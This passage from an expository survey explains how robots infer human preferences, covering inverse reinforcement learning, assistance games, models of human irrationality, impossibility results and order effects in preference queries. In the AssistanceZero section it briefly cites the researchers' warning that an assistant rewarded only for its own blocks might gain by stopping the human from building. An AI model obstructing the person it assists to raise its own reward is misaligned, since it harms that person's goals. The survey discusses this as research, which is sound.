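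They tested this in a maze of 49 squares, where the robot unlocked two of the four doors around a cart at each step and the human moved the cart towards three rewards. They also used random environments with 200 states. A comparison learner saw only the human's response to the robot's first policy, and after a few episodes the interactive robot's regret was much lower. In a second version, the human was Boltzmann-rational and the robot saw single trajectories instead of whole policies. The comparison learner now kept receiving new trajectories from the same environment, but it improved much less than the interactive robot. So the benefit came from the variety of situations as well as the amount of data. The humans were simulated, and the curves average only five or ten runs. The simulated humans also saw the robot's policy in advance, whereas a real person would have to work it out from the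 robot's actions.

### When the robot cannot choose the tasks

A household robot has little control over which tasks it faces. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) compares a robot that chooses its tasks with one that doesn't. Each task has a known reward, such as points for parking a car in a tight space. The person adds a reward θ that the robot doesn't know and that stays the same across tasks, such as a reward for courtesy to other drivers.

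If the robot picks the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. It sets up an environment where, in each state, the person can either stay or leave for a reference state worth 0. If the robot adds a task reward of −0.5 for staying and the person stays, θ is at least 0.5 in that state. If the person leaves, θ is at most 0.5 there. Each task halves the range of possible values for every state. If the values lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find each of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

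If the robot does not choose the tasks, it proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates the right policy only when the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. The robot keeps the remaining candidates for θ inside an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each of the d unknown numbers in θ, and acts on the candidate at the centre. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the robot draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. The robot makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. No method can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε).

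A robot that makes few mistakes has not necessarily learned θ. If the same task comes up every day, the robot can perform it perfectly just by copying the first correction. The guarantee also depends on the person noticing failures. Amin and colleagues suggest that a shortfall nobody notices should not count as a mistake, which is hard to accept when the damage appears later. When the person corrects the robot with a single trajectory, Amin and colleagues have that trajectory start from the state where the robot went wrong, because a fresh run might never reach it.

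### When the two want different things

A car and a pedestrian at a junction each have their own destination, so neither should only maximise the other's reward. Mao and colleagues study a learner that interacts with an expert and can observe its own reward but not the expert's. Their algorithm, BISIRL, works on two levels. At the lower level, the learner acts alongside the expert, records the trajectories and adjusts its estimate of the expert's reward function to make those trajectories as likely as possible. At the upper level, it adjusts a second set of parameters, representing its own reward function, so that the resulting joint policy earns it more real reward.

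The learner can observe its own reward, but Mao and colleagues still have it fit a reward function so that both halves of the joint policy belong to the same game. The two levels affect each other. A change at the upper level changes how the learner behaves, so the expert responds differently and the lower level gets different evidence. To improve the upper level, the learner needs the *hypergradient*, the slope of its expected reward once these effects are included. Calculating it exactly takes time proportional to the square of the trajectory's length. BISIRL estimates it by shifting all the parameters at once in a random direction and then in the opposite one, which takes time proportional to the length.

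Mao and colleagues prove that after K rounds the average squared size of the hypergradient is O(1/√K), so four times as many rounds halve the bound. A small hypergradient means that small changes to the upper-level parameters would no longer help much, but the learner may still not have found the expert's true reward function or the best policy. The proofs also build the joint policy from the sum of the two players' reward functions, although in the stated problem each player maximises its own.

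The four experiments were simulations: a game in which two agents hide a target's identity from an adversary, a StarCraft battle with two allied units, a navigation task with a human and a robot, and a computer-security task. The table shows the learner's average score with each of four methods. The first method is given both true reward functions. The cooperative method, from Kleine Büning and colleagues, assumes that the two functions are identical.

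| Environment | Both rewards known | BISIRL | Cooperative method | Ordinary IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden target | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Human and robot navigation | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Security | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

BISIRL comes within 5% of the first column every time. The cooperative method does so only in StarCraft, where the two players actually share a reward. In the hidden-target row, the weaker methods score higher than the one with full information. Mao and colleagues computed both players' policies from the learned reward functions, so a learner with a poor model of the adversary may have played against an easy opponent. The scores therefore measure how closely each method reproduces full-information play, not how well the learner would do against the real adversary.

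### A larger assistance game

Earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a small Minecraft-like world, a human builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one. The assistant can only move, place blocks and break them, so it cannot ask questions.

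A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Giving it points only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building. In their own method, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and the assistant uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of actions and choose a move. With a simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard method, and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

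The assistant's training depended on a good imitation of a human builder. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 sessions and compared eight models of human builders. After ten minutes, real people had finished 80% of a house. Models that maximised reward had finished at least 99%, but they predicted people's actions poorly. The best model that only imitated the recordings predicted people well but had finished only 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning reached 75%, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

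They then tested it on real players. Each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, and then alone, with an expert human helper, with the new assistant, and with an assistant that had learned by imitating the expert. Participants rated the human expert's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, the new assistant's at 3.1 and the imitator's at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone (p < 0.05). When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, the new assistant broke others like them, so one correction could fix several of its mistakes. This is good evidence that a robot can infer a goal from actions alone, but the goal was an exact, fixed plan, and a preference about coffee and laptops is seldom that definite.

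### Is the person teaching?

The same action can mean different things depending on whether the person is trying to teach. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a *literal* human, who just wants to get there, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a *pedagogic* human would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed. After seeing the person stay on the pavement, it lowers that probability to one third if it assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes they are teaching. Ruling out the grass entirely may be a mistake if the person was only walking to work.

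Milli and Dragan prove that this error is the worse one to make. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that human H and robot R share, with the subscript L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then

U(H_P, R_P) ≥ U(H_P, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_P).

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the type of human it is designed for. The middle step holds because a pedagogic human, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. Therefore, a literal robot paired with a pedagogic human never does worse than a robot designed for a pedagogic human but paired with a literal one.

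They checked this against demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people in a grid of coloured tiles. Some participants earned money only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn money for the learner's score. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. But when people were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, although the difference was not significant. Under the theorem, the pedagogic robot should do better in this case if its model of how people teach is correct.

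Only 70% of the people who had a reason to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations, this mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, still better than the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Milli and Dragan then gave the pedagogic robot a model of people that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. This model predicted people's actions much better, but the robot's conclusions about the reward function were no more accurate.

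They prove that a better prediction of behaviour can even make those conclusions worse. Their artificial example can be adapted to the kitchen. Three quick people and six careful people each carry a cup, and they can now also take a middle route. One quick person and two careful people take it, which is a third of each group. If the robot's human model has exactly these frequencies, seeing someone on the middle route leaves its estimate that the person is careful at 50%. A less accurate model, in which two thirds of careful people take that route, raises the estimate to 67%, which is the true proportion among the three people who took it. The less accurate model does better because its error cancels out the error in the robot's starting estimate, which was 50% although twice as many people were careful as quick. Starting from the true proportions, the accurate model would also have given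 67%.

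## How rational must the person be for the answers to be informative?

A robot that knows whether someone is teaching can still misread them, because people also misjudge distances, give in to habits and forget that the laptop is there. The human models so far have mostly covered such lapses with one assumption, Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often than worse ones. In full, the formula is

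P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s. The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow that reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call it the rationality constant. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfect rationality. For two options whose rewards differ by Δ, the person picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

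Suppose the true difference Δ is 1. A person with β = 0.5 picks the better option 62% of the time, and a person with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time. The choices depend only on the product βΔ, so the robot cannot work out β and Δ separately from this one comparison. If the person's β is 0.5 but the robot assumes it is 2, the robot calculates from the 62% that βΔ is 0.5 and therefore that Δ is 0.25. It correctly identifies the better option but underestimates the strength of the person's preference by a factor of four.

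If the robot learns everything from answers it misreads in this way, all its estimates shrink by the same factor, so the best route stays the best. But it can choose the wrong route when it combines the answers with something it already knows. Suppose the robot knows that each step takes 1 point off a route's value to the person, and it learns the penalty for crossing the laptop from choices between routes of equal length. The true penalty is 8 points, but the robot infers 2. The short route now seems to be worth 4 points and the long one 3, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop.

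### Random noise and systematic error

Random mistakes mostly slow the robot down. When people give their usual answer 90% of the time, as in the coffee query, a robot that starts at 50% needs just under four answers on average to become 99% sure what type of person it is dealing with. If people gave their usual answer only 60% of the time, the robot would need nearly sixty answers, but it would still reach 99%, provided its human model had the right error rate.

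A habit is worse. Suppose a careful person is half asleep in the morning and takes the short route on eight days out of ten, but under the robot's human model, careful people take the long route 90% of the time. Every short trip multiplies the odds in favour of "quick" by nine, and every long trip divides them by nine. After ten mornings the odds are 9⁶, or about 531,000 to one, in favour of the wrong answer. Another ten such mornings square those odds. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the candidate that gives the observed behaviour the highest probability under the human model, and if the model is wrong, that may not be the true one.

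Steinhardt and Evans consider a procrastinator who has nine days to write a paper. Each day the person can work, for a reward of −1, or wait, for a reward of 0. Finishing the paper brings a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. A fully rational person would either do the work on the first day or never do it, but many people care about a task and still leave it to the last day. Steinhardt and Evans inferred R from such a person's daily choices, using two different models of human behavior.

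One model assumed optimal behaviour plus random noise. With this model, after six days of waiting, the program was nearly certain that the person did not care about the paper. When the person finished on the ninth day, the estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started, because under this model only very heavy noise could account for the whole sequence. The other model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs. With that model, the program never became confident that the person didn't care. Allowing for noise therefore did not stop the person's bias from misleading the program. In the talk *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, Evans adds the example of a person who smokes every week but wishes to quit. He notes that standard IRL can be "arbitrarily mistaken" about biased people even in simple problems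 like these, although a modified version can recover their true preferences.

Systematic errors can also arise without bias, when the robot is wrong about what a person knows, remembers or can do. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the robot assumes that the person knew this, it will conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, the robot may infer that they enjoy resetting it. And if the robot wrongly believes that a person could have done something, it may infer that they strongly preferred not to. One question could clear up the café case, but the robot will ask it only if it allows for the possibility that its model is wrong.

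Testing a robot's predictions may not expose the error either. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a person does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A robot that models the person as enjoying boring work predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A robot that models the goal correctly, but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it, may predict less accurately. Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable to reply that the way the person works would reveal the goal, but they point out that in language modelling, programs that treated a sentence as a string of words out-predicted programs that used its grammatical structure. Like Milli and Dragan's result about teaching, these examples mean that a designer cannot simply choose the human model that predicts behaviour best.

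### How much damage a small error does

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters how the error in the conclusions grows with the error in the model. Skalse and Abate study this question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a discouraging result and a hopeful one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the human model by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They measure the error in the conclusion by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

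In tasks with a continuous range of actions, even a tiny error in the human model can leave the robot badly wrong about the person. Hong and colleagues show that for any human model, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person for whom this happens. That person stays within the tolerance of the model in every state, and the demonstrated actions are the ones they are most likely to take. Yet the squared error in what the robot infers about them is more than half of the largest possible.

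A kitchen example shows how this can happen. Suppose people with one unusual reward function are strongly drawn to putting cups almost exactly 41.37 cm from the laptop. The range of distances is so narrow that this quirk hardly changes their behaviour overall, but the robot's only observation is of someone putting a cup down at 41.37 cm. The robot would infer the unusual reward function if its model of people included the quirk, but otherwise it will infer a different one. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the actions the robot happened to record.

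Their hopeful result rules out quirks like this. It requires the person's choices to change smoothly with the reward function, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if the reward for chocolate keeps rising, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla. Let θ* be the true reward parameters, θ̃ the inferred ones, π* the person's real policy and π̃ the robot's model of it. Then

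E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)],

where the average on the left is over possible sets of demonstrations, the one on the right is over the states the person visits, and c measures how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the reward. If the model's error falls by half, so does the limit on the squared error in the conclusion. Hong and colleagues show that the error in the model is in turn at most proportional to the strength of two common biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about the effects of one's actions.

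The limit can be too loose to be useful. In the example with β = 0.5 and an assumed β of 2, if reward differences lie between −1 and 1, c is about 0.06 and the formula gives a limit of about 7.5. The actual squared error, once the robot has plenty of answers, is about 0.56, and no squared error in that range can exceed 4. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, and they warn that relying on the limit in such a case could give someone a catastrophically wrong reward function without their knowing it.

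Their experiments are more reassuring. In three grid worlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or who overestimated their control over events, and small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also had a robot infer where players were trying to land in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. Ten people played, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed they were expert pilots misjudged their target. The robot's estimates steadily improved as the researchers gradually shifted its human model from the expert towards the imitation.

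In that test, however, every step moved the model directly towards the right answer, and the robot had to infer only one number. A designer who corrects one bias at a time, without knowing the others, approaches the right answer less directly.

### When a bias helps

Chan and colleagues found that an irrational person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, which they had not expected. They modeled eight kinds of irrationality by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. This equation defines the value of a state as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. For example, replacing the best choice with a noisy one gives Boltzmann rationality, lowering the discount factor gives short-sightedness, and inflating the probabilities of good outcomes gives optimism.

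The simulations placed these people in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, and the robot had the correct model of each person. With each bias set to its most favourable strength, the robot learned more from seven of the eight kinds of biased people than from a perfectly rational person after 30-step trajectories (p < 0.001). The exception was people with a distorted perception of gains and losses. Many other bias strengths made learning harder.

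Rational people with different preferences often do the same thing. A perfectly rational person takes the long route every morning, whether the penalty for crossing the laptop is 4 points or 400. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the short route about 27% of the time if the penalty is 4 and almost never if it is 400, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how much they mind. Chan and colleagues prove that in some choices a rational person's behaviour carries no information about the reward function, while a Boltzmann-rational person's complete policy identifies it exactly.

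They found the same effect in a driving simulator with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward function was, and the robot gained 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. A driver who planned three steps ahead also merged, unless speed mattered a great deal, in which case they left the road to overtake. The robot gained 0.70 units from this driver.

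These benefits depend on the robot having the right model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had the robot treat all the biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were often worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one farther away. The robot concludes that they value the two about equally.

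A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. A robot given the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one using the Boltzmann model, and even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another did less harm than treating the bias as noise. But all the people in the study were simulated, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

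### Learning the bias from behaviour

The robot could try to learn the person's bias together with the reward function. Evans and others did this in 2016 for simulated people choosing between vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. Some of these people only made random errors, some let a nearby doughnut shop divert them from their plans without foreseeing it, and some foresaw the temptation. Each type came in two versions, one that knew which places were open and one that was unsure.

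In 2019, Rohin Shah and others tried a more ambitious approach, which was to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks without listing the possible biases in advance. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge. According to Chan and colleagues, the approach improved very little on the Boltzmann model, which Shah's team attributed to the brittleness of their neural network.

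A robot can learn someone's biases by observing them in tasks where the person's reward function is already known. But experimenters can only infer a real person's reward function from what the person does or reports, so if they are wrong about the person's biases, they will also be wrong about the reward function. Chan and colleagues give this as one reason for using simulations.

### Planners and rewards

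More data does not remove this difficulty. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann describe behaviour as the result of a hidden reward function R and a hidden *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The robot observes only the policy π = p(R), and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy.

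Suppose a person always carries the coffee the long way round. Under the "careful" reward function, the long route scores 3 and the short one −2, so a rational planner picks the long route. If every sign is reversed, the person wants to spill coffee on the laptop, and the long route scores −3 and the short one 2. An anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst option, also takes the long route. Or the person might want nothing at all and have an indifferent planner that takes the long route whatever the reward function is.

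| Planner | Reward function | What the person does | What a robot that accepts this pair will try to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| rational | careful | takes the long route | keep coffee away from the laptop |
| anti-rational | careful with every sign reversed | takes the long route | carry coffee over the laptop |
| indifferent | zero everywhere | takes the long route | nothing in particular |

Amin and Singh's remedy for ordinary ambiguity, observing the person in other environments, does not help here because an anti-rational person with reversed preferences behaves the same as the rational one in every environment. In fact, any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

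Armstrong and Mindermann show how much the robot can lose as a result. Their argument uses the reward function R with the largest gap between its best and worst possible policies, scaled so that these score 100 and 0. Both R and −R fit what the robot has seen. A policy that scores less than 50 under R loses more than 50 points if R is the true reward. A policy that scores 50 or more loses at least 50 points if −R is the true reward. So whatever the robot does, it cannot rule out losing at least half as much as it would in the worst possible case.

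### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a later version of the paper, Mindermann and Armstrong show that this does not work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the pair.

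Applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the behaviour in every pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The indifferent pair is about as simple as the behaviour, because its planner just lists what the person does in each situation and ignores the reward. Another pair is almost as simple. Its planner takes whichever action gives the most immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 point for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

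A believable pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. They support it with the variety of human judgements about what is rational and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule.

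Even without the conjecture, one can show that simplicity fails to separate a reward function from its opposite. Flipping two signs in a program for the believable pair produces the reversed pair and adds very little to the program's length. The argument assumes a sensible programming language, in which operations such as flipping a sign are short. One could invent a language that describes the believable pair with a single symbol, but only by building the answer into it.

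Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point without the formalism in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* on Arbital. He imagines an AI system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considers even this version of the problem wide open. The table would include the person's reply to every question the system could ask, so asking more questions does not solve the problem unless the system assumes that some replies are sincere and well informed.

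Christiano also argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour only enables an AI system to imitate them. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of human error that identifies which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. He thinks simple error models are adequate in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not in designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that there is always a right answer. A principled method for identifying what the human brain is optimising might well return "reproductive success", which is not what anyone building an assistant is looking for.

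### Assumptions that the data cannot supply

Nobody seriously believes that the person in the kitchen is an anti-rational vandal. Mindermann and Armstrong take this as evidence that people rely on more than observation and simplicity when they judge one another. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some prior assumptions. These *normative assumptions*, as Mindermann and Armstrong call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The robot cannot deduce them from behaviour.

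Fairly weak assumptions would exclude the strange pairs above. If the robot assumes that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, it can discard the anti-rational planner. If it assumes that people would act differently if they wanted something different, it can discard the indifferent one. If it assumes that people care about results, such as a dry laptop, it can discard a reward function that rewards them for whatever they do. The robot still couldn't infer from these assumptions how strong a habit or a temptation is.

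Boltzmann rationality is also a very strong normative assumption, because it treats every departure from the best choice as noise. Evans's six types of restaurant-goer are another normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that his method worked well because none of the six was anti-rational, and they stress that they don't mean this as a criticism, since every method has to assume something. Even with only six types, some of the results showed only that the person either made very noisy choices or was prone to unforeseen temptation.

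If the designer asks people which of their own actions were mistakes, the answers may not be fully reliable. People's judgements of their own values and rationality vary, sometimes with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and people don't notice all of their own biases. Mindermann and Armstrong also cite research in which people from different cultures explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. If a robot relies on these judgements, its conclusions will reflect the outlook of the people who made them.

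The theorem covers a robot with no assumptions about planners, and every working system makes some, so it does not show that reward learning fails in practice. But it means that a designer can't test the central assumption just by collecting more behaviour, because the alternatives would predict exactly the same behaviour.

### People who are still learning

In the human models above, the person's policy is also fixed. But people get better at steering a robot arm with practice, and someone who is new to jazz may not know how much they like it until they have heard some. The work below assumes that the underlying reward function stays the same and that the person is only learning what they want or how to get it.

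*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example that amounts to a machine with two buttons. Button A delivers an apple and button B a banana, but with probability ε the machine swaps them. A person who knows the machine presses the button for the fruit they prefer. As ε rises to 0.5, their choice of button matters less and reveals less, until at 0.5 it reveals nothing. A newcomer's first press is uninformative because they don't know what the buttons do, but their second is informative. Someone who pressed A and got an apple will tend to press A again if they like apples and switch if they dislike them. A robot that saw which fruit came out can infer the preference from this reaction. This works even at ε = 0.5, because the newcomer reacts as if the buttons made a difference, although they don't.

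Giles and Chan tested the idea in a grid world with 25 possible reward functions, so the robot initially gave the true one a 4% probability. When the demonstrators' choices were very noisy (β = 2), the robot learned more from those who were still learning than from those who had settled into a fixed policy. With less noise (β = 10), it learned more from the settled ones. A settled demonstrator gives strong evidence about which behaviour is best, while a learner gives weaker evidence about many questions, because each change in behaviour shows how they felt about what had just happened.

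When the robot mistook a learner for a settled person, or a settled person for a learner, the probability it assigned to the true reward function had barely risen above 4% after 181 trajectories. It did much better when it knew that the person was learning but was wrong about the learning rule. For one type of learner, the probability reached at least 20% under most of the incorrect rules tested.

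When the robot assumed that the learner had already finished learning, the earliest trajectories misled it most. Giles and Chan think this justifies the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording starts. With a good model of learning, the rehearsal would be worth recording too. However, their robot had considerable advantages because it knew the simulated learner's initial beliefs and everything the learner had experienced.

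*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* provides mathematical guarantees for a robot that sees a person's choices but not how much the person enjoyed the results. What the robot can learn depends on what it may assume about the learner. One version assumes only that the person has *no regret* in the long run. If R*(a) is the true reward for option a, and a_t is the person's choice at time t, then

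T · max_a R*(a) − Σ_t R*(a_t)

grows more slowly than the number of choices T, so the average loss per choice shrinks to zero. The robot can then identify the person's favourite option by a very simple method. At each step, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person chose last and 0 to everything else. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a robot that acts on this estimate loses at most 1 point more in total than the learner does. When there are several states, it loses at most one extra point for each.

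Under this assumption, the robot can't learn anything else in general. Suppose someone has chosen a thriller every evening from the start. They have no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally. No method can use the choices alone to tell these cases apart, so in one of them the robot's total error grows in proportion to T.

The other version assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational with respect to their current estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate approaches the truth. The robot can then recover the whole reward function, up to a constant, by counting choices. If someone picks thrillers 73% of the time and romances 27% of the time, and β is 1, the difference in reward is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Early choices, made before the person knows the rewards well, distort the counts, but they make up a shrinking share of the total. If the person's total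 error over T choices grows in proportion to √T, the robot's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so after a hundred times as many choices its average error is roughly a tenth as large.

The guarantee is weaker when people rarely choose one of the options, because the limit on the error contains the factor 1/κ, where κ is the probability of the least popular option. The factor is about 4 if someone picks romances 27% of the time and 100 if they pick them 1% of the time. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the error in the robot's predictions of the learner's eventual choice probabilities has a limit without this factor. The robot also has to know β. If it assumed β was 2 in this example, its estimate of the difference between thrillers and romances would be half the true value.

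A robot that can ask questions can learn about preferences that it couldn't infer from watching a person's ordinary choices. For example, it could ask the thriller fan to choose between a romance and a western, neither of which they would pick unprompted. But if they have never seen a western, they can only guess, and the robot's human model has to allow for that.

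## Does being asked change what a person says or wants?

If a robot asks someone who has never seen a western whether they would rather watch a western or a romance, they will usually still answer. Psychologists have two main accounts of where such answers come from. In one, people store their preferences and look them up when asked, with some error. The Boltzmann-rational model fits this account because it combines a fixed reward function with random noise. In the other, which Paul Slovic set out in 1995, people often construct a preference while they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. On this account, the robot's question helps cause the preference it is meant to measure.

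*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that people construct preferences when asked about them. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people may choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale. In the kitchen, such a person would pick the long route but rate the short one higher. If people do this systematically, no single reward function explains both the choice and the rating. In 1964, Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many seem to have had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

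Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed *query theory* to describe how people might construct preferences. According to the theory, people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what reasons there are for owning a mug and what reasons there are against it. The first question brings up more reasons than later ones, partly because those reasons interfere with recalling others. This would explain why people ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it, since sellers first consider reasons to have it and buyers first consider reasons not to. When experimenters had people consider the reasons in the opposite order, the price gap shrank or disappeared. Similarly, a robot that first asks what could go wrong on the short route may hear more support for the long route than a robot that first asks about time.

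Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a spectrum, from settled preferences to replies with no preference behind them. Constructed preferences lie in between and still carry some information. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, a robot can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A, unless the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as which option the robot showed first.

### Cancelling out an order effect

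*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people described nonexistent differences between the pairs. Because the pairs were identical, the whole preference came from the layout.

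A robot can correct for an effect like this if it works with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. Log-odds of 0 mean the two answers are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the log-odds equal the difference in reward between the two options.

Suppose a person prefers B to A by 0.5 on this scale, but whichever option the robot shows first gains 1.

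| Shown first | Log-odds of choosing A | A chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 62% |
| B | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 | 18% |
| Average of the two log-odds | −0.5 | 38% |

A robot that always shows A first will conclude that the person prefers A by 0.5 in log-odds, and more answers will only make it more confident in that wrong estimate. If it uses each order equally often, which experimenters call *counterbalancing*, the shifts toward whichever option comes first cancel, and the average is the true preference. The robot has to average the log-odds, not the percentages. Here the person picks A 62% of the time when A is first and 18% of the time when B is first, so the log-odds are 0.5 and −1.5, which average to −0.5. Averaging the percentages instead gives 40%, or log-odds of −0.4.

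A robot rarely asks about the same pair often enough to calculate these percentages. Instead, it can randomise the order of the two options in every query, add a term for the effect of order to its model of the person, and estimate that term from all the answers together. This assumes that the effect is about the same size for every pair.

When a question asks for an amount, people may similarly anchor on an irrelevant number, an effect Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec studied in 2003. If a robot asks someone to set a feature's weight with a slider, the slider's starting position could act as an anchor. Randomizing the starting position would spread the error in both directions but would not remove it from any single answer.

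Counterbalancing fails if the first question creates a preference. Suppose someone has no preference between A and B, but choosing an option makes them like it more, which raises their log-odds of choosing it later by 1. The robot shows A first, and they pick A 73% of the time because of its position. It then asks again with B first. If they picked A before, their new liking for A cancels the advantage of B's position, and they pick A 50% of the time. If they picked B before, both effects favour B, and they pick A only 12% of the time. Overall, they pick A 40% of the time on the second question. The average of the log-odds from the two questions is about 0.3 in favour of A, although the person started with no preference.

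The robot could also show A first to half of a large group and B first to the other half, and use only their first answers. The average would then be 0, which is correct for these people before the question. But after answering, each person prefers one option by 1, so the estimate no longer describes any of them.

### Liking what one has chosen

For half a century, psychologists thought they had good evidence that choosing changes preferences. In the *free-choice paradigm*, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. The traditional explanation is that people feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, when their actions and attitudes conflict, and they reduce it by adjusting their attitudes.

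Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the gap between people's ratings of chosen and rejected options can grow after a choice even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a person rates two albums 7 out of 10, but the ratings are imprecise and the person's real liking is 6.5 for one and 7.5 for the other. They will probably choose the one they like better. When they rate the albums again, the new ratings will be 6.5 and 7.5 on average. The gap between the chosen and rejected albums then appears to have grown by one point if they chose the album they like better, or shrunk by one point if they chose the other. If they choose the better-liked album 73% of the time, the gap grows by 0.46 points on average, because the choice reflects a difference in liking that the first ratings didn't capture.

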